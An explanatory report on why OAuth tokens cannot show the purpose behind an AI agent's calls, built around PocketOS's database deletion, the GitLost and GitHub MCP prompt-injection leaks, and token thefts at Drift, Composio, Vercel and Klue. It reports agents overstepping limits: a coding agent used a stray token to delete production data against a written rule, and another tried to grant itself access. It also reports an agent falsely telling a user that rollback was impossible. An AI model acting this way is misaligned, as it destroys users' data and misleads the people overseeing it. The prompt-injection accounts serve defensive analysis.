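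When the assistant calls a tool through MCP, it sends the tool's name and inputs, but not the task the user typed. A bank can make a transfer with that information, but it can't tell why the transfer was requested. Otsuka and colleagues count the lack of any verifiable reference to the consent or decision behind a tool call among MCP's main weaknesses. Sending the whole conversation to every service would provide the missing context but reduce the user's privacy. If she asked the assistant to pay Bob, the bank would receive a request that mentions her email, and the mail provider would learn that she was about to make a payment.

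A service can't confirm that a payment is right by relying on the assistant's own explanation, such as "paying Bob the $100 he is owed". If R. Vale's hidden instructions can make the assistant send $900, they can also make it attach a suitable reason. An assistant that has misread the email would give a sincere reason for the wrong payment. A digital signature on the explanation would prove only that it came from the assistant. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat the agent as untrusted and reject any defense that relies on the agent's own report of whether it behaved correctly.

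Services also leave the task out of the check for practical reasons. Bertocci notes that self-contained tokens are especially common where different organizations run the authorization server and the service. Once the service has the issuer's public key, it can decide on its own whether to accept a token, even if the authorization server is slow or unavailable. Checking whether a call fits the task would make the service depend on another party that knows the task, or on its own software to interpret it. An agent that makes dozens of calls for one task would trigger this check on every call.

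Finally, OAuth comes from a time when a service could infer a good deal about a program's purpose from its identity. The photo-printing service in the 2012 standard's example had one job, fixed in code, so a photo site could guess what a request was for from its `client_id`. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that OAuth at first assumed static relationships, in which a client knew in advance which servers it would deal with. They are discussing how clients find the right server, not what clients are for, but both assumptions suited the same kind of software. A general-purpose assistant's `client_id` identifies the product but doesn't show what a request is for.

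The people who maintain OAuth have begun to write about agents, but so far about other problems. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) adds four attacks to the official security advice. In one, a malicious set of tools on an agent platform steals the code that a user's login produces for an honest set of tools, which gives the attacker access to the user's account there. All four attacks concern who ends up with a credential or a consent, not what a legitimate client does with a token it obtained properly. That is a reasonable scope for a login standard, but it means that OAuth leaves others to check what the token is used for.

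### What services check besides the token

Services don't necessarily check only the token. In the protocol outline of the 2012 standard on bearer tokens, by Jones and Hardt, the service validates the token "and if valid, serves the request". But the OAuth 2.1 draft adds that a request must also meet the service's "other policy requirements", and Bertocci tells services to combine the token's scopes with any other contextual information they have. Neither specifies what the extra rules should be, so they vary from one service to the next. The surveys of MCP servers recorded how callers log in but not which further rules the servers apply, so they can't show how many services check only the token.

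The most basic extra check is whether the user has access to what the assistant requests. When a token grants permission to read files, a well-built service lets the assistant read only the files its user can open. This can be a significant limit in a company, where most employees have access to only part of the data.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request, although nobody had told it to. The application can refuse if it recognizes the caller as the assistant, which has no right to change permissions. But if the company has connected the assistant through a shared administrator account,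 the application applies the administrator's rights and makes the change.

The same thing can happen when an MCP server calls the service behind it. TianPan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) describes a shared service account as one of the quick fixes developers use here. The service then checks what the shared account is allowed to do, which could be far more than the user is allowed to do. Another quick fix is to forward the user's token unchanged. The Model Context Protocol forbids this, partly because a forwarded token can bypass rate limits, request validation and traffic monitoring, which may depend on which service the token was issued for.

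Services can also apply rules to the details of a request. MCP lets a server choose which scopes to require based on a call's arguments, so a bank could require an extra scope for transfers above $500. If an MCP server checks only the login, an agent that has logged in can use every tool the server offers. Otsuka and colleagues say this of MCP servers in general, but the protocol does not require servers to work that way.

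The table applies the common checks to the user's bank account, with invented limits.

| Check | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own rights | Reading another customer's balance | Any transfer the user could make herself |
| Rules for single records | A transfer out of a savings account that she has locked | The same transfer out of her current account |
| Rate limit of ten transfers an hour | An assistant stuck in a loop, after ten payments | One payment of $900 |
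| Spending cap of $500 per transfer | The $900 payment to R. Vale | $499 to R. Vale |
| Fraud detection | A payment to an account linked to earlier scams | A modest payment to an account with a clean history |

These checks can prevent serious losses. A cap reduces a possible loss of $900 to at most $500 per transfer, and combining it with a rate limit also limits the hourly total. Fraud detection comes closest to testing a payment's purpose, because it checks whether the payment looks like something this customer would want. But it relies on her past behavior, and people often have good reasons for doing something new, so a first payment to a new landlord can look much like a first payment to a thief.

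All five checks would give the same result if the user had given the assistant a different task, or no task at all. Sharma and colleagues describe this as the difference between access control, which sets standing boundaries for every task, and authorization, which concerns what an agent may do for one task. When the user owes only $100, a $500 cap allows as much overpayment as an "up to $500" scope. The cap also blocks a $900 payment that the user wants, so lowering it to catch more mistakes will block more legitimate payments.

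Payments are also easier to check than mailbox searches, because a bank can set rules on amounts and payees and has strong reasons to look for fraud. A search for Bob's email and a search for old tax returns are both single requests within the user's rights, and neither has an amount to cap. If the mail provider has no reason to treat one search as more suspicious than the other, its decision depends only on whether the token is valid.

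### What the log shows afterwards

If the bank notices nothing at the time, the user may notice the missing $900 a week later, and somebody then has to find out what happened. A careful bank's log of the two payments might look like this:

```
10:20:14  customer-48213  assistant-app  token 9f31c2  transfer  Bob      100
10:21:02  customer-48213  assistant-app  token 9f31c2  transfer  R. Vale  900
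```

This is about as good as an ordinary log gets. It records the assistant separately from the user because the token contains both `client_id` and `sub`. But it can't show whether the user asked for the second payment, the assistant made a mistake, or somebody tricked the assistant. The token's identifier doesn't distinguish the two payments either, because the assistant uses the same token for everything it does at the bank in that hour.

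Other arrangements record less. If the assistant uses a personal access token or the user's own login, the log may show only the user, as though she had made both payments by hand. If it works through a shared account, the log may show the account but no person. Biometric Update's article describes how this leaves no record of who wanted a change or whether anybody approved it. For an agent that runs with its own credentials, Bertocci recommends that `sub` identify the application, so the token doesn't identify any person.

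These weaker arrangements are common. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 43% of organizations used shared or generic service accounts for agents and 31% said agents sometimes operated under a person's identity. More than half gave agents workload identities, which are credentials belonging to a piece of software, so many organizations evidently used several methods at once. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys.

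The first survey's most quoted result is less certain. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations can't clearly tell AI agents from humans, but Security Point Break says 68% could not "very clearly" distinguish them. If "very clearly" was the top answer on a scale, the 68% may include organizations that can tell agents from people reasonably well. Aembit, which sells access management for software and AI agents, commissioned the survey.

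A security incident can cost more when a company can't tell who did what. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Still Logging In as Humans* considers a data breach through a login that an employee and an agent shared. To limit how many people it must notify under privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR, the company needs evidence of what the intruder did and didn't reach. Kiteworks argues that a log which mixes the employee's actions with the agent's can't provide that evidence, so the company has to assume the largest possible exposure. Kiteworks sells data-security products, and how much a company must disclose depends on the law and the case, but a mixed log does make it harder to show what an intruder reached.

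Some of this is fairly easy to fix. Services can record the `client_id`, companies can stop sharing accounts, and an OAuth extension called token exchange can identify the user and the agent separately in one token. An investigator would then know which agent made the $900 payment and for whom. To learn why, she would still need records from several companies. The mail provider's log may show that the assistant opened the stranger's message at 10:20, and the bank's log shows the payment a minute later. Otsuka and colleagues point out that no common record links a user's request to the resulting calls, so she would have to match the entries by time. Only the assistant's own history contains the task, and this history is usually kept by the company that runs the assistant, whose product may be at fault.

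## How does an agent do damage with a valid token that nobody stole?

An assistant might pay the wrong person because it misread Bob's email or followed instructions that a stranger had hidden in another email. Either way, the request passes the bank's check because the token is valid.

Mistakes by the agent and instructions planted by an attacker call for different precautions. A mistake can happen in even the most routine task and is hard to predict, but it has no deliberate target. An attacker will go after the most valuable thing the agent's token can reach, and can try another wording if one fails.

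### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for rental businesses, mostly car rental. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published a long and angry account the next day. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS hosted its systems with a company called Railway. According to Crane, events went like this:

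1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it settled on deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files, as the way to fix the problem.
3. It needed a token for this, went looking, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains with Railway's command-line tool.
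4. It sent Railway's API a single command containing the token, the function `volumeDelete` and the ID of a volume.
5. Railway deleted the volume. It held the production data, and the backups disappeared with it.

By Crane's count, this took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Crane's company eventually got all of its data back.

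Crane also asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed a staging deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID, and had broken a written rule against destructive commands. Crane calls this a confession. The Daily WTF, a website about software disasters, objects that a language model asked to explain itself produces plausible text from the text it has been given, including its rules. The objection is sound, so the agent's explanation about staging is only a reasonable guess. The command is better evidence, and it shows that a staging task ended in the loss of production data.

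Railway's check worked as designed, and the API treated the call as it would have treated one from a deployment script. Crane's reason for creating the token did not affect the decision, because Railway had no record of that reason.

The agent also never used the MCP server that Railway had built for agents, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab writes that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that can only be true of an agent that acts only through the server. This agent could run commands on a developer's machine, and a bearer token in a file there worked as well for the agent as for Crane.

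An agent can behave like this without finding a stray token. The company assistant in the Biometric Update article also met an obstacle and took a more direct route, trying to grant access itself. Vivek Vuppala, who wrote the article, says it "was being helpful". He concludes that the application should refuse such a call whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted it. In his design, the agent's connection can only look up who has access. A separate service holds the credential for changing access, and the agent never sees it. PocketOS had no such separation, since the agent could read the file that contained the powerful token.

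### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", with no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that the one in this case happened to have the widest access possible. Railway's documentation, *Public API*, describes tokens limited by environment or resource, but none limited by operation.

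| Credential | What it covers | Could it delete a production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in all workspaces | Yes, and this one did |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes |
| Project token | One environment of one project | Yes, if that environment is production |
| OAuth token | The workspaces or projects the user picks | Depends on the access granted and the user's own role |

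None of the first three lets a customer choose "domains only" or even "read only". In August 2026 a customer, dimau, asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token so that an agent couldn't damage production. In the accepted answer, another user said that Railway had none, and that it would be wise to tell the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS's agent had broken a similar instruction four months earlier.

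The two sides nearly agree on how Crane came to have such a powerful token. Crane says he got no warning during the process. Abdelwahab concedes that the right scope wasn't obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. The Daily WTF's writer tried creating a project token and found neither a warning nor a step for choosing permissions. The token's scope depended on which dashboard page the writer had started from.

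#### Would a project token have saved the database?

Whether a project token could have deleted the production volume depends on which environment the token was for. According to Railway's documentation, a project token for staging works only in staging, so it should not have been able to delete the production volume. But Crane needed a token to manage the domains of his company's services. If those were the live services, as seems likely, a project token for the job would have been a production token, and it could have deleted the volume. The Daily WTF came to the same conclusion, and a later customer complaint supports it. In *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* (September 2026), 0xsikipon reported that project tokens could create, update and delete volumes, but not rename them.

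Crane may not have been able to use a project token. In *Railway CLI rejects newly created tokens for non-interactive CI auth*, a thread on Railway's help forum, the user andreahlert explains that project tokens support only deployment commands in the command-line tool. If that restriction already applied in April and excluded the domain commands, the narrower token Abdelwahab points to would not have worked for Crane's task.

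A project token would still have protected PocketOS's other projects and environments, which the account token also exposed. To protect this database, Crane needed a token that could only change domains. Other hosting companies separate permissions this way. Northflank's *Delete volume* lists deleting volumes as a separate permission. In August, Qovery (2026) introduced tokens that customers define action by action, because a token that can modify an environment can often delete it too. Qovery argues that an agent, unlike a person, can't judge whether it is safe to use that extra power.

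#### Were the backups lost?

Crane says that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so one call destroyed both. He cites a line in Railway's documentation, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which is still among the caveats in Railway's *Backups*. Abdelwahab answers that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any backups, and that the API call had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

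Both accounts can be true. Crane could neither see nor restore the surviving copies himself, and for the first 30 hours Railway couldn't tell him whether they would help.

Railway's staff already knew about the weak point. In *Postgress volume lost*, another customer, antjanlaban, reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same API call on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to volumes deleted in the dashboard. The employee didn't mention disaster backups. Perhaps the backups couldn't have helped in that case, or perhaps Railway searches more thoroughly after a public outcry.

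### Making deletion reversible

Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard could already be recovered for 48 hours, but those deleted through the API could not. Railway extended the same protection to the API within a week of the PocketOS deletion, and announced the change on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too, and that it planned to review how customers choose a token.

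This safeguard suits the problem well because Railway doesn't have to work out what the caller wanted. It can treat every deletion as a possible mistake, and the main drawback is having to store the data for two more days. The safeguard protects equally against agents, faulty scripts and tired engineers.

Somebody still has to notice the deletion within the 48 hours. Crane complained to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, because people quickly notice when a rental company's database disappears. If an agent deleted an old archive on the Friday of a long weekend, the 48 hours could run out before anyone looked. The application also stays down until somebody restores the volume, so PocketOS would still have had an outage, though probably a short one.

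Whoever restores the data shouldn't rely on the agent for advice. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a user's database during a freeze, despite orders to change nothing. The agent then told the user that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data.

Software also needs a way to detect that a deletion is provisional. In August 2026, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still described deletion as permanent. That month, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer named meirelon reported as a bug that the API had confirmed a deletion but the volume remained. The new grace period probably caused this. An agent that saw the same thing might conclude that the deletion had failed and try something more drastic.

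Customers who would rather not depend on their host's grace period can follow older advice. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance for companies that run agents, written by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They recommend unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. If PocketOS had kept a recent copy with a second provider, the account token would not have given the agent access to it.

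None of this helps once an action has had effects outside the service. A bank may be unable to recall a payment after a thief has withdrawn the money, and nobody can make a secret private again after it has appeared on a public web page.

### An agent that follows a stranger's instructions

In July 2026 the security company Noma showed how an agent could publish such secrets, in a demonstration it named GitLost. GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private. Outsiders can post an "issue", normally a bug report or a request, on a public repository. GitHub had recently launched Agentic Workflows, which let an AI agent handle issues automatically.

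The workflow that Noma tested read the text of an issue and replied with a public comment. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), it could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers posted an issue that looked like a routine request but contained instructions for the agent. The agent followed them, read a private repository and published its contents in a public comment.

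This leak was so large almost entirely because the permission was so broad. Answering an issue usually requires access only to the public repository where someone posted it. If the workflow had been able to read only that repository, the agent could have followed the same instructions without revealing anything that wasn't already public.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the problem to configuration. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix it. These views are more compatible than they seem, because GitHub can't patch a language model so that it never obeys the text it reads, but whoever sets up a workflow can decide which repositories that workflow can read.

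That decision is harder when the agent needs the private code, for example to check whether a bug in a public library also affects the company's own products. Rittenhouse and Johnson say the danger comes from combining sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders in one agent. The workflow's owner could keep the agent's read access but remove its ability to post publicly, and have an employee send the reply.

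In May 2025, more than a year before GitLost, Invariant Labs used a planted issue to make an assistant connected through GitHub's MCP server expose a user's private repositories. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the assistant could reach them because the server worked with the user's whole account. The product was different from the one in GitLost, but the permission was too broad in much the same way. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on agents in automated software pipelines, describes why this keeps happening. Such an agent inherits the workflow's privileges, including a token for the repository and often the ability to run commands.

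Both GitHub cases were demonstrations by security companies, and no victim lost anything. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article from August 2026, acknowledges that the best-known injection cases are still demonstrations like these. It also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. Microsoft (2026) reports attempts in real public repositories, aimed at several vendors' agents. Neither finding shows how often such attempts succeed.

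At the end of May 2026, attackers took over other people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to attach new email addresses to them. They used no hidden instructions. The assistant acted as a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, using Meta's authority on the attackers' behalf. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the Obama White House account briefly showed pro-Iranian images and messages. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) says that the assistant seems to have had permission to change accounts without any way to verify who owned them. Removing unneeded functions from its credential would have done little to prevent the attack, because changing account details was part of its job.

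### Whose failure was it?

Both the model's mistake and the token's broad permissions contributed to the loss. A more careful model would have stopped at the mismatched credential and asked, and PocketOS would not have lost its database that Friday. Model quality largely determines how often such mistakes happen, but it doesn't explain why a token for managing domains could destroy a database. A report by antjanlaban describes a similar loss without mentioning an agent.

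It would also be unwise to wait for a model that never errs. Crane was paying for what he calls the flagship model and had given it explicit safety rules, but he concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control." Waiting would be even less wise for injection, because attackers adapt. SC Media cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 of the proposed defenses tested.

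The Daily WTF criticizes everyone involved but mostly blames PocketOS. In its view, the company left a powerful token where an agent could find it, didn't learn what the token could do, and relied on its main host for recent backups. The exposed token, not the model's bad judgement, explains how an agent with a staging task came to hold a production credential. Crane says in his defense that he would never have stored the token had he known its power. That is a fair criticism of Railway, but even a token that can only change domains can take a company's website offline, so it shouldn't be kept in a project file.

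Keeping secrets away from an agent is hard because the agent often needs one of them. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an engineer whose project instructions pointed a coding assistant to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. Once, when the file was missing, it collected every credential in the computer's environment settings instead. The account comes from NordLayer, which found the incident with its own monitoring product, but the setup is fairly ordinary.

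In GitLost and Meta, the agents used access that somebody had deliberately given them, so poor secret-keeping doesn't explain those cases either. The table shows what would probably have happened in each case if one thing had been different.

| One change | PocketOS | GitLost | Meta's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges correctly | No deletion | No leak | No takeovers, if it has some way to check ownership |
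| No stray credentials within reach | No deletion | Same leak | Same takeovers |
| Access only to the functions and data the job needs | No deletion | Nothing private to leak | Same takeovers, since the job covers every customer's account |
| The service can undo the action for 48 hours | An outage, then full recovery | Same leak | Owners get their accounts back, after the defacement |

The strongest remaining disagreement is over what a valid credential proves. Crane wants destructive calls to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. The Daily WTF is skeptical, since most cloud providers' APIs don't require this. It argues that the right credentials are hard enough to obtain that the provider can assume anyone who has them means what they ask.

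That assumption was reasonable while the caller was an engineer or a script an engineer had tested. Abdelwahab, whose company had built its API on that assumption, writes that a person running a command knows why, while an agent acts on an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, says in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* that the agent "guessed wrong with root access". If an agent can pick up a credential and act on a guess, holding the credential is weak evidence that anybody wanted the result.

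But the compulsory confirmation Crane proposes would stop all the deployment scripts that delete old test volumes at night, when nobody is there to answer a text message. A 48-hour delay lets those scripts keep running, which may be why Railway adopted the delay for every deletion and didn't require confirmation.

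## What happens when an agent's tokens are stolen?

PocketOS's agent sent the deletion command itself, but a thief who copies an agent's token can bypass the agent and send requests to the service from another computer. The service runs the same check and finds the token valid.

Thieves rarely need to go after users one at a time. If an assistant runs on its maker's servers, the maker keeps the tokens for every mailbox, bank account, or other service its customers have connected. The customers have no tokens on their own machines.

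### Why one company holds so many tokens

Agarwal explains in an article for the security company Averlon that an application stores its users' tokens on its own servers so that it can call services on their behalf. An agent that works while its user is away needs the tokens to be stored this way. Encrypting them gives only limited protection, because the software has to decrypt a token before each request, and an intruder who controls the software can usually do the same.

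Integration platforms bring even more tokens together. Building and maintaining connections to Gmail, Slack or GitHub takes work, so some agent developers use ready-made ones from a specialist such as Composio. After a break-in in May 2026, Composio listed leaked connections that add up to 5,042, and said they were about 0.3% of its active total (Composio, 2026). That implies roughly 1.7 million active connections at one company. Many of the users may never have heard of Composio, because they deal only with their agent's developer.

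### Why passwords and second factors don't help

Multi-factor login requires a password and something more, such as a code from a phone. The user goes through it only when she connects the assistant, so a thief with an access token can use it without logging in. To use a stolen refresh token, a thief normally also needs the application's own credentials, but an intruder on the application's servers can often find those in the same place as the tokens.

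Jaime Blasco, a founder of Nudge Security, says in Petri's *Why OAuth Blind Spots Keep Putting SaaS Supply Chains at Risk*, "Once you've got that OAuth token in your hands, it's game over". This is slightly overstated, because a service can check more than the token, and a few companies escaped because their services did.

Theft is also hard to notice. Microsoft reviewed a year of data thefts from customers of Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. The thieves' activity often looked just like the normal work of the integration whose tokens they had taken, because such integrations already read large numbers of records automatically. It also set off no ordinary sign-in alarms.

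### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn visitors' conversations into sales leads in Salesforce. Its owner, Salesloft, traced the theft of Drift's OAuth tokens to its own GitHub account, which intruders had entered between March and June 2025. According to Salesloft's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruders downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then moved into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens, which connected Drift to its customers' systems. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

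Google's advisory on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the use of these tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves first counted the records of each kind in a customer's Salesforce account. They then exported records in bulk, including user lists and support cases, and searched them for passwords and cloud access keys, which people paste into support cases when they ask for help.

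On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect but, as Krebs on Security (2025) reports, didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the thieves had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. The thieves held tokens for services including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security.

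Google told The Hacker News (2025) that this breach "potentially impacted" over 700 organizations. This is the figure usually given for the breach, but it is not a count of companies that confirmed losing data.

### Context.ai and Vercel

In June 2025, Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Trend Micro traces a later break-in to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February 2026.

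According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March, hired investigators, informed one customer and closed the product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens as well.

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, wasn't a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings had apparently permitted. Vercel (2026) says that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker then read some customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers keep API keys and database passwords, so one stolen token led to further credentials.

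Vercel described the affected customers as a "limited subset" and a small number found later, but gave no count. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026. Vercel warned that the break-in at Context.ai might have affected hundreds of users at many other organizations.

### Composio

Composio's attacker got in through an internal agent. According to the company, the break-in went like this:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, until one opened an internal "agentic tool" that monitored Composio's systems and reported broken connections.
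2. Through this tool, the attacker gained access to the automated systems that repair connections.
3. The attacker registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox, the isolated environment where Composio runs tools for its customers' agents.
4. This eventually let the attacker run any code there.

Composio advised customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. Of the leaked connections, 5,001 were to GitHub. The other 41 were to services such as Gmail, Jira and Slack, and 19 of those 41 belonged to Composio's own test accounts.

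The 5,241 API keys in press accounts of the breach are a different kind of credential, which customers use to call Composio. They were in a temporary store that the attacker "likely" reached, though Composio did not confirm that anyone took them. Until the incident, a customer who switched off a masking option could apparently read users' access tokens through Composio's interface, so a thief with that customer's key might have been able to read them too. Composio deleted every API key created before late on 22 May, after warning customers that their products would stop working unless they switched to new keys. It also revoked connections to about 100 kinds of service, but it could not revoke some tokens.

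Composio also found that the attacker had used certain employees' stolen Gmail tokens to enter other internal systems. Those systems offered "magic link" login, which emails the user a link instead of asking for a password. Anyone who can read the mailbox can request a link and open it. Permission to read someone's mail can therefore allow logging in as that person elsewhere, a risk unlikely to be stated on any consent screen.

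### Klue

Klue sells information about competitors to sales teams and connects to the systems those teams use. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that on 11 June 2026 an intruder used a GitHub personal access token to add code to Klue's integration service. The code collected customers' credentials, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and alerted Klue the next day, and Klue cut off the intruder that morning. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) puts the earliest activity at 12:56 UTC on 11 June, so the theft took about a day. A group calling itself Icarus began sending extortion emails four days later.

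How the intruder first got in is slightly unclear. Help Net Security's *LastPass customer data exposed through Klue supply chain attack* (2026) reports Klue's explanation that the attack began with a credential created for a limited pilot in 2022. Huntress (2026), a security company that lost data in the breach, similarly describes a long-unused credential that still worked, left over from an abandoned prototype. The GitHub token may well be that credential, but Klue does not link the two in its summary, and the investigators could not establish how the intruder obtained the token.

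Klue has not published a total either. BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach* reported in late June that the company had not said how many clients the breach affected. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, names 15 organizations in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), including several security companies. Huntress mentions an unverified list of nearly 200 names from a second unauthorized party.

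| Breach | Way in | Credentials taken | What they opened | Dates | Known number affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's cloud environment | OAuth access and refresh tokens | Customers' Salesforce records, a few mailboxes, possibly many other services | Data theft 8–18 August 2025 | Over 700 organizations "potentially impacted" |
| Context.ai and Vercel | Context.ai's cloud environment | OAuth tokens | A Vercel employee's Google account, then customers' stored secrets | Break-in found March 2026, disclosed 19 April | No count |
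| Composio | An internal AI tool | Tokens for connected services, possibly API keys | Mostly GitHub accounts | 21 May 2026 | 5,001 GitHub connections and 41 others; 5,241 API keys potentially exposed |
| Klue | A GitHub personal access token, possibly from a 2022 pilot | OAuth access and refresh tokens | Customers' sales records | 11–12 June 2026 | 15 organizations named, no total |

### Wide scope, long lifetime, or neither?

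The token's wide scope caused most of the damage at Vercel. An office suite needs to open and edit documents. If the token had allowed only that, the attacker could have read the employee's documents, which might have been harmful enough, but would probably not have gained control of the account. The effect of the token's lifetime is harder to judge. Closing a product doesn't cancel tokens that somebody has already copied, but neither company says when the attacker used this one, so it may not have been old. Separately from the token, the way Vercel stored customers' variables also affected what the attacker could get. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which made it unreadable afterwards, and the attacker got only variables without that mark.

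If the intruder got into Klue through the pilot credential, the clearest failure was that the credential still worked about four years after it was needed. Lifetime was less clearly the problem with the customers' own tokens, because the intruder used them within a day. Datadog found signs of refresh tokens in only some of the affected Salesforce accounts, so in the others the stolen access tokens were evidently enough.

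How much each of Klue's customers lost then depended on how much access the intruder had. The intruder exported everything within reach, and Huntress found that its stolen data included a file from a payments integration it had installed but never used. Some of the intruder's queries failed because the account had no permission to read the table. The GitHub token also had more access than a leftover token should, since it let its holder change the code of a live service.

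In the Drift case, both limits were weak. A chatbot that passes on sales leads needs to create records and look up contacts, but most customers probably had no need for it to export thousands of support cases. The tokens also remained usable for 12 days after the first known theft. Shorter-lived access tokens alone would not have prevented this, because the thieves had refresh tokens too. The passwords in the support cases were a separate weakness, since someone had typed them into a system that was never meant to store secrets.

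Composio did not publish the scopes or lifetimes of the 5,001 GitHub tokens, so nobody outside the company can say how much either contributed. One of the leaked tokens could read Composio's own production code, which the company hurriedly obscured so that the attacker couldn't study it for further weaknesses. The API keys, as is usual, stayed valid until Composio deleted them. But the main cause was that the attacker was running code inside the system that used the live tokens. While an attacker has that access, a vendor that replaces an expired token may give the attacker the new one too.

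The same applies to the concentration of tokens in all four cases. Even if every customer had granted Klue only the access its product needed, a single break-in would still have reached all of them.

### What AI had to do with it

The fact that Drift, Context.ai and Composio all sell AI products does little by itself to explain the thefts. The thieves didn't trick Drift's chatbot. They wanted the tokens behind it, and a scheduling tool's tokens would have been just as useful if they gave the same access to Salesforce. Klue's breach involved no agent at any step that its investigators describe.

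Agents played a larger part in the Context.ai case. The suite let them act across a user's other applications, which gives both the developer and the user a reason to choose "Allow All". In the Composio break-in, an AI tool was part of the attack path. The attacker could get from a program for reporting faults to the systems that could repair them.

Two of the victims also think the attackers used AI. Composio states that a language model generated the attack patterns and that the attacker was "likely augmented by advanced AI systems". Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected AI had accelerated the attack because of the attacker's speed and knowledge of Vercel's systems. This is plausible, but neither company published evidence that would let an outsider check it, and companies that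 have just lost their customers' secrets have some reason to describe the attacker as highly capable.

This weakness is older than agents. In 2018, Fernandes and colleagues designed an automation system so that anyone who broke into the platform would get only tokens with narrow permissions. Thieves can also get tokens without breaking into a vendor. Microsoft describes how, in mid-2025, callers posing as IT support talked employees into approving a malicious application disguised as a Salesforce tool. The employees logged in properly and pressed "allow", and the attackers received valid tokens.

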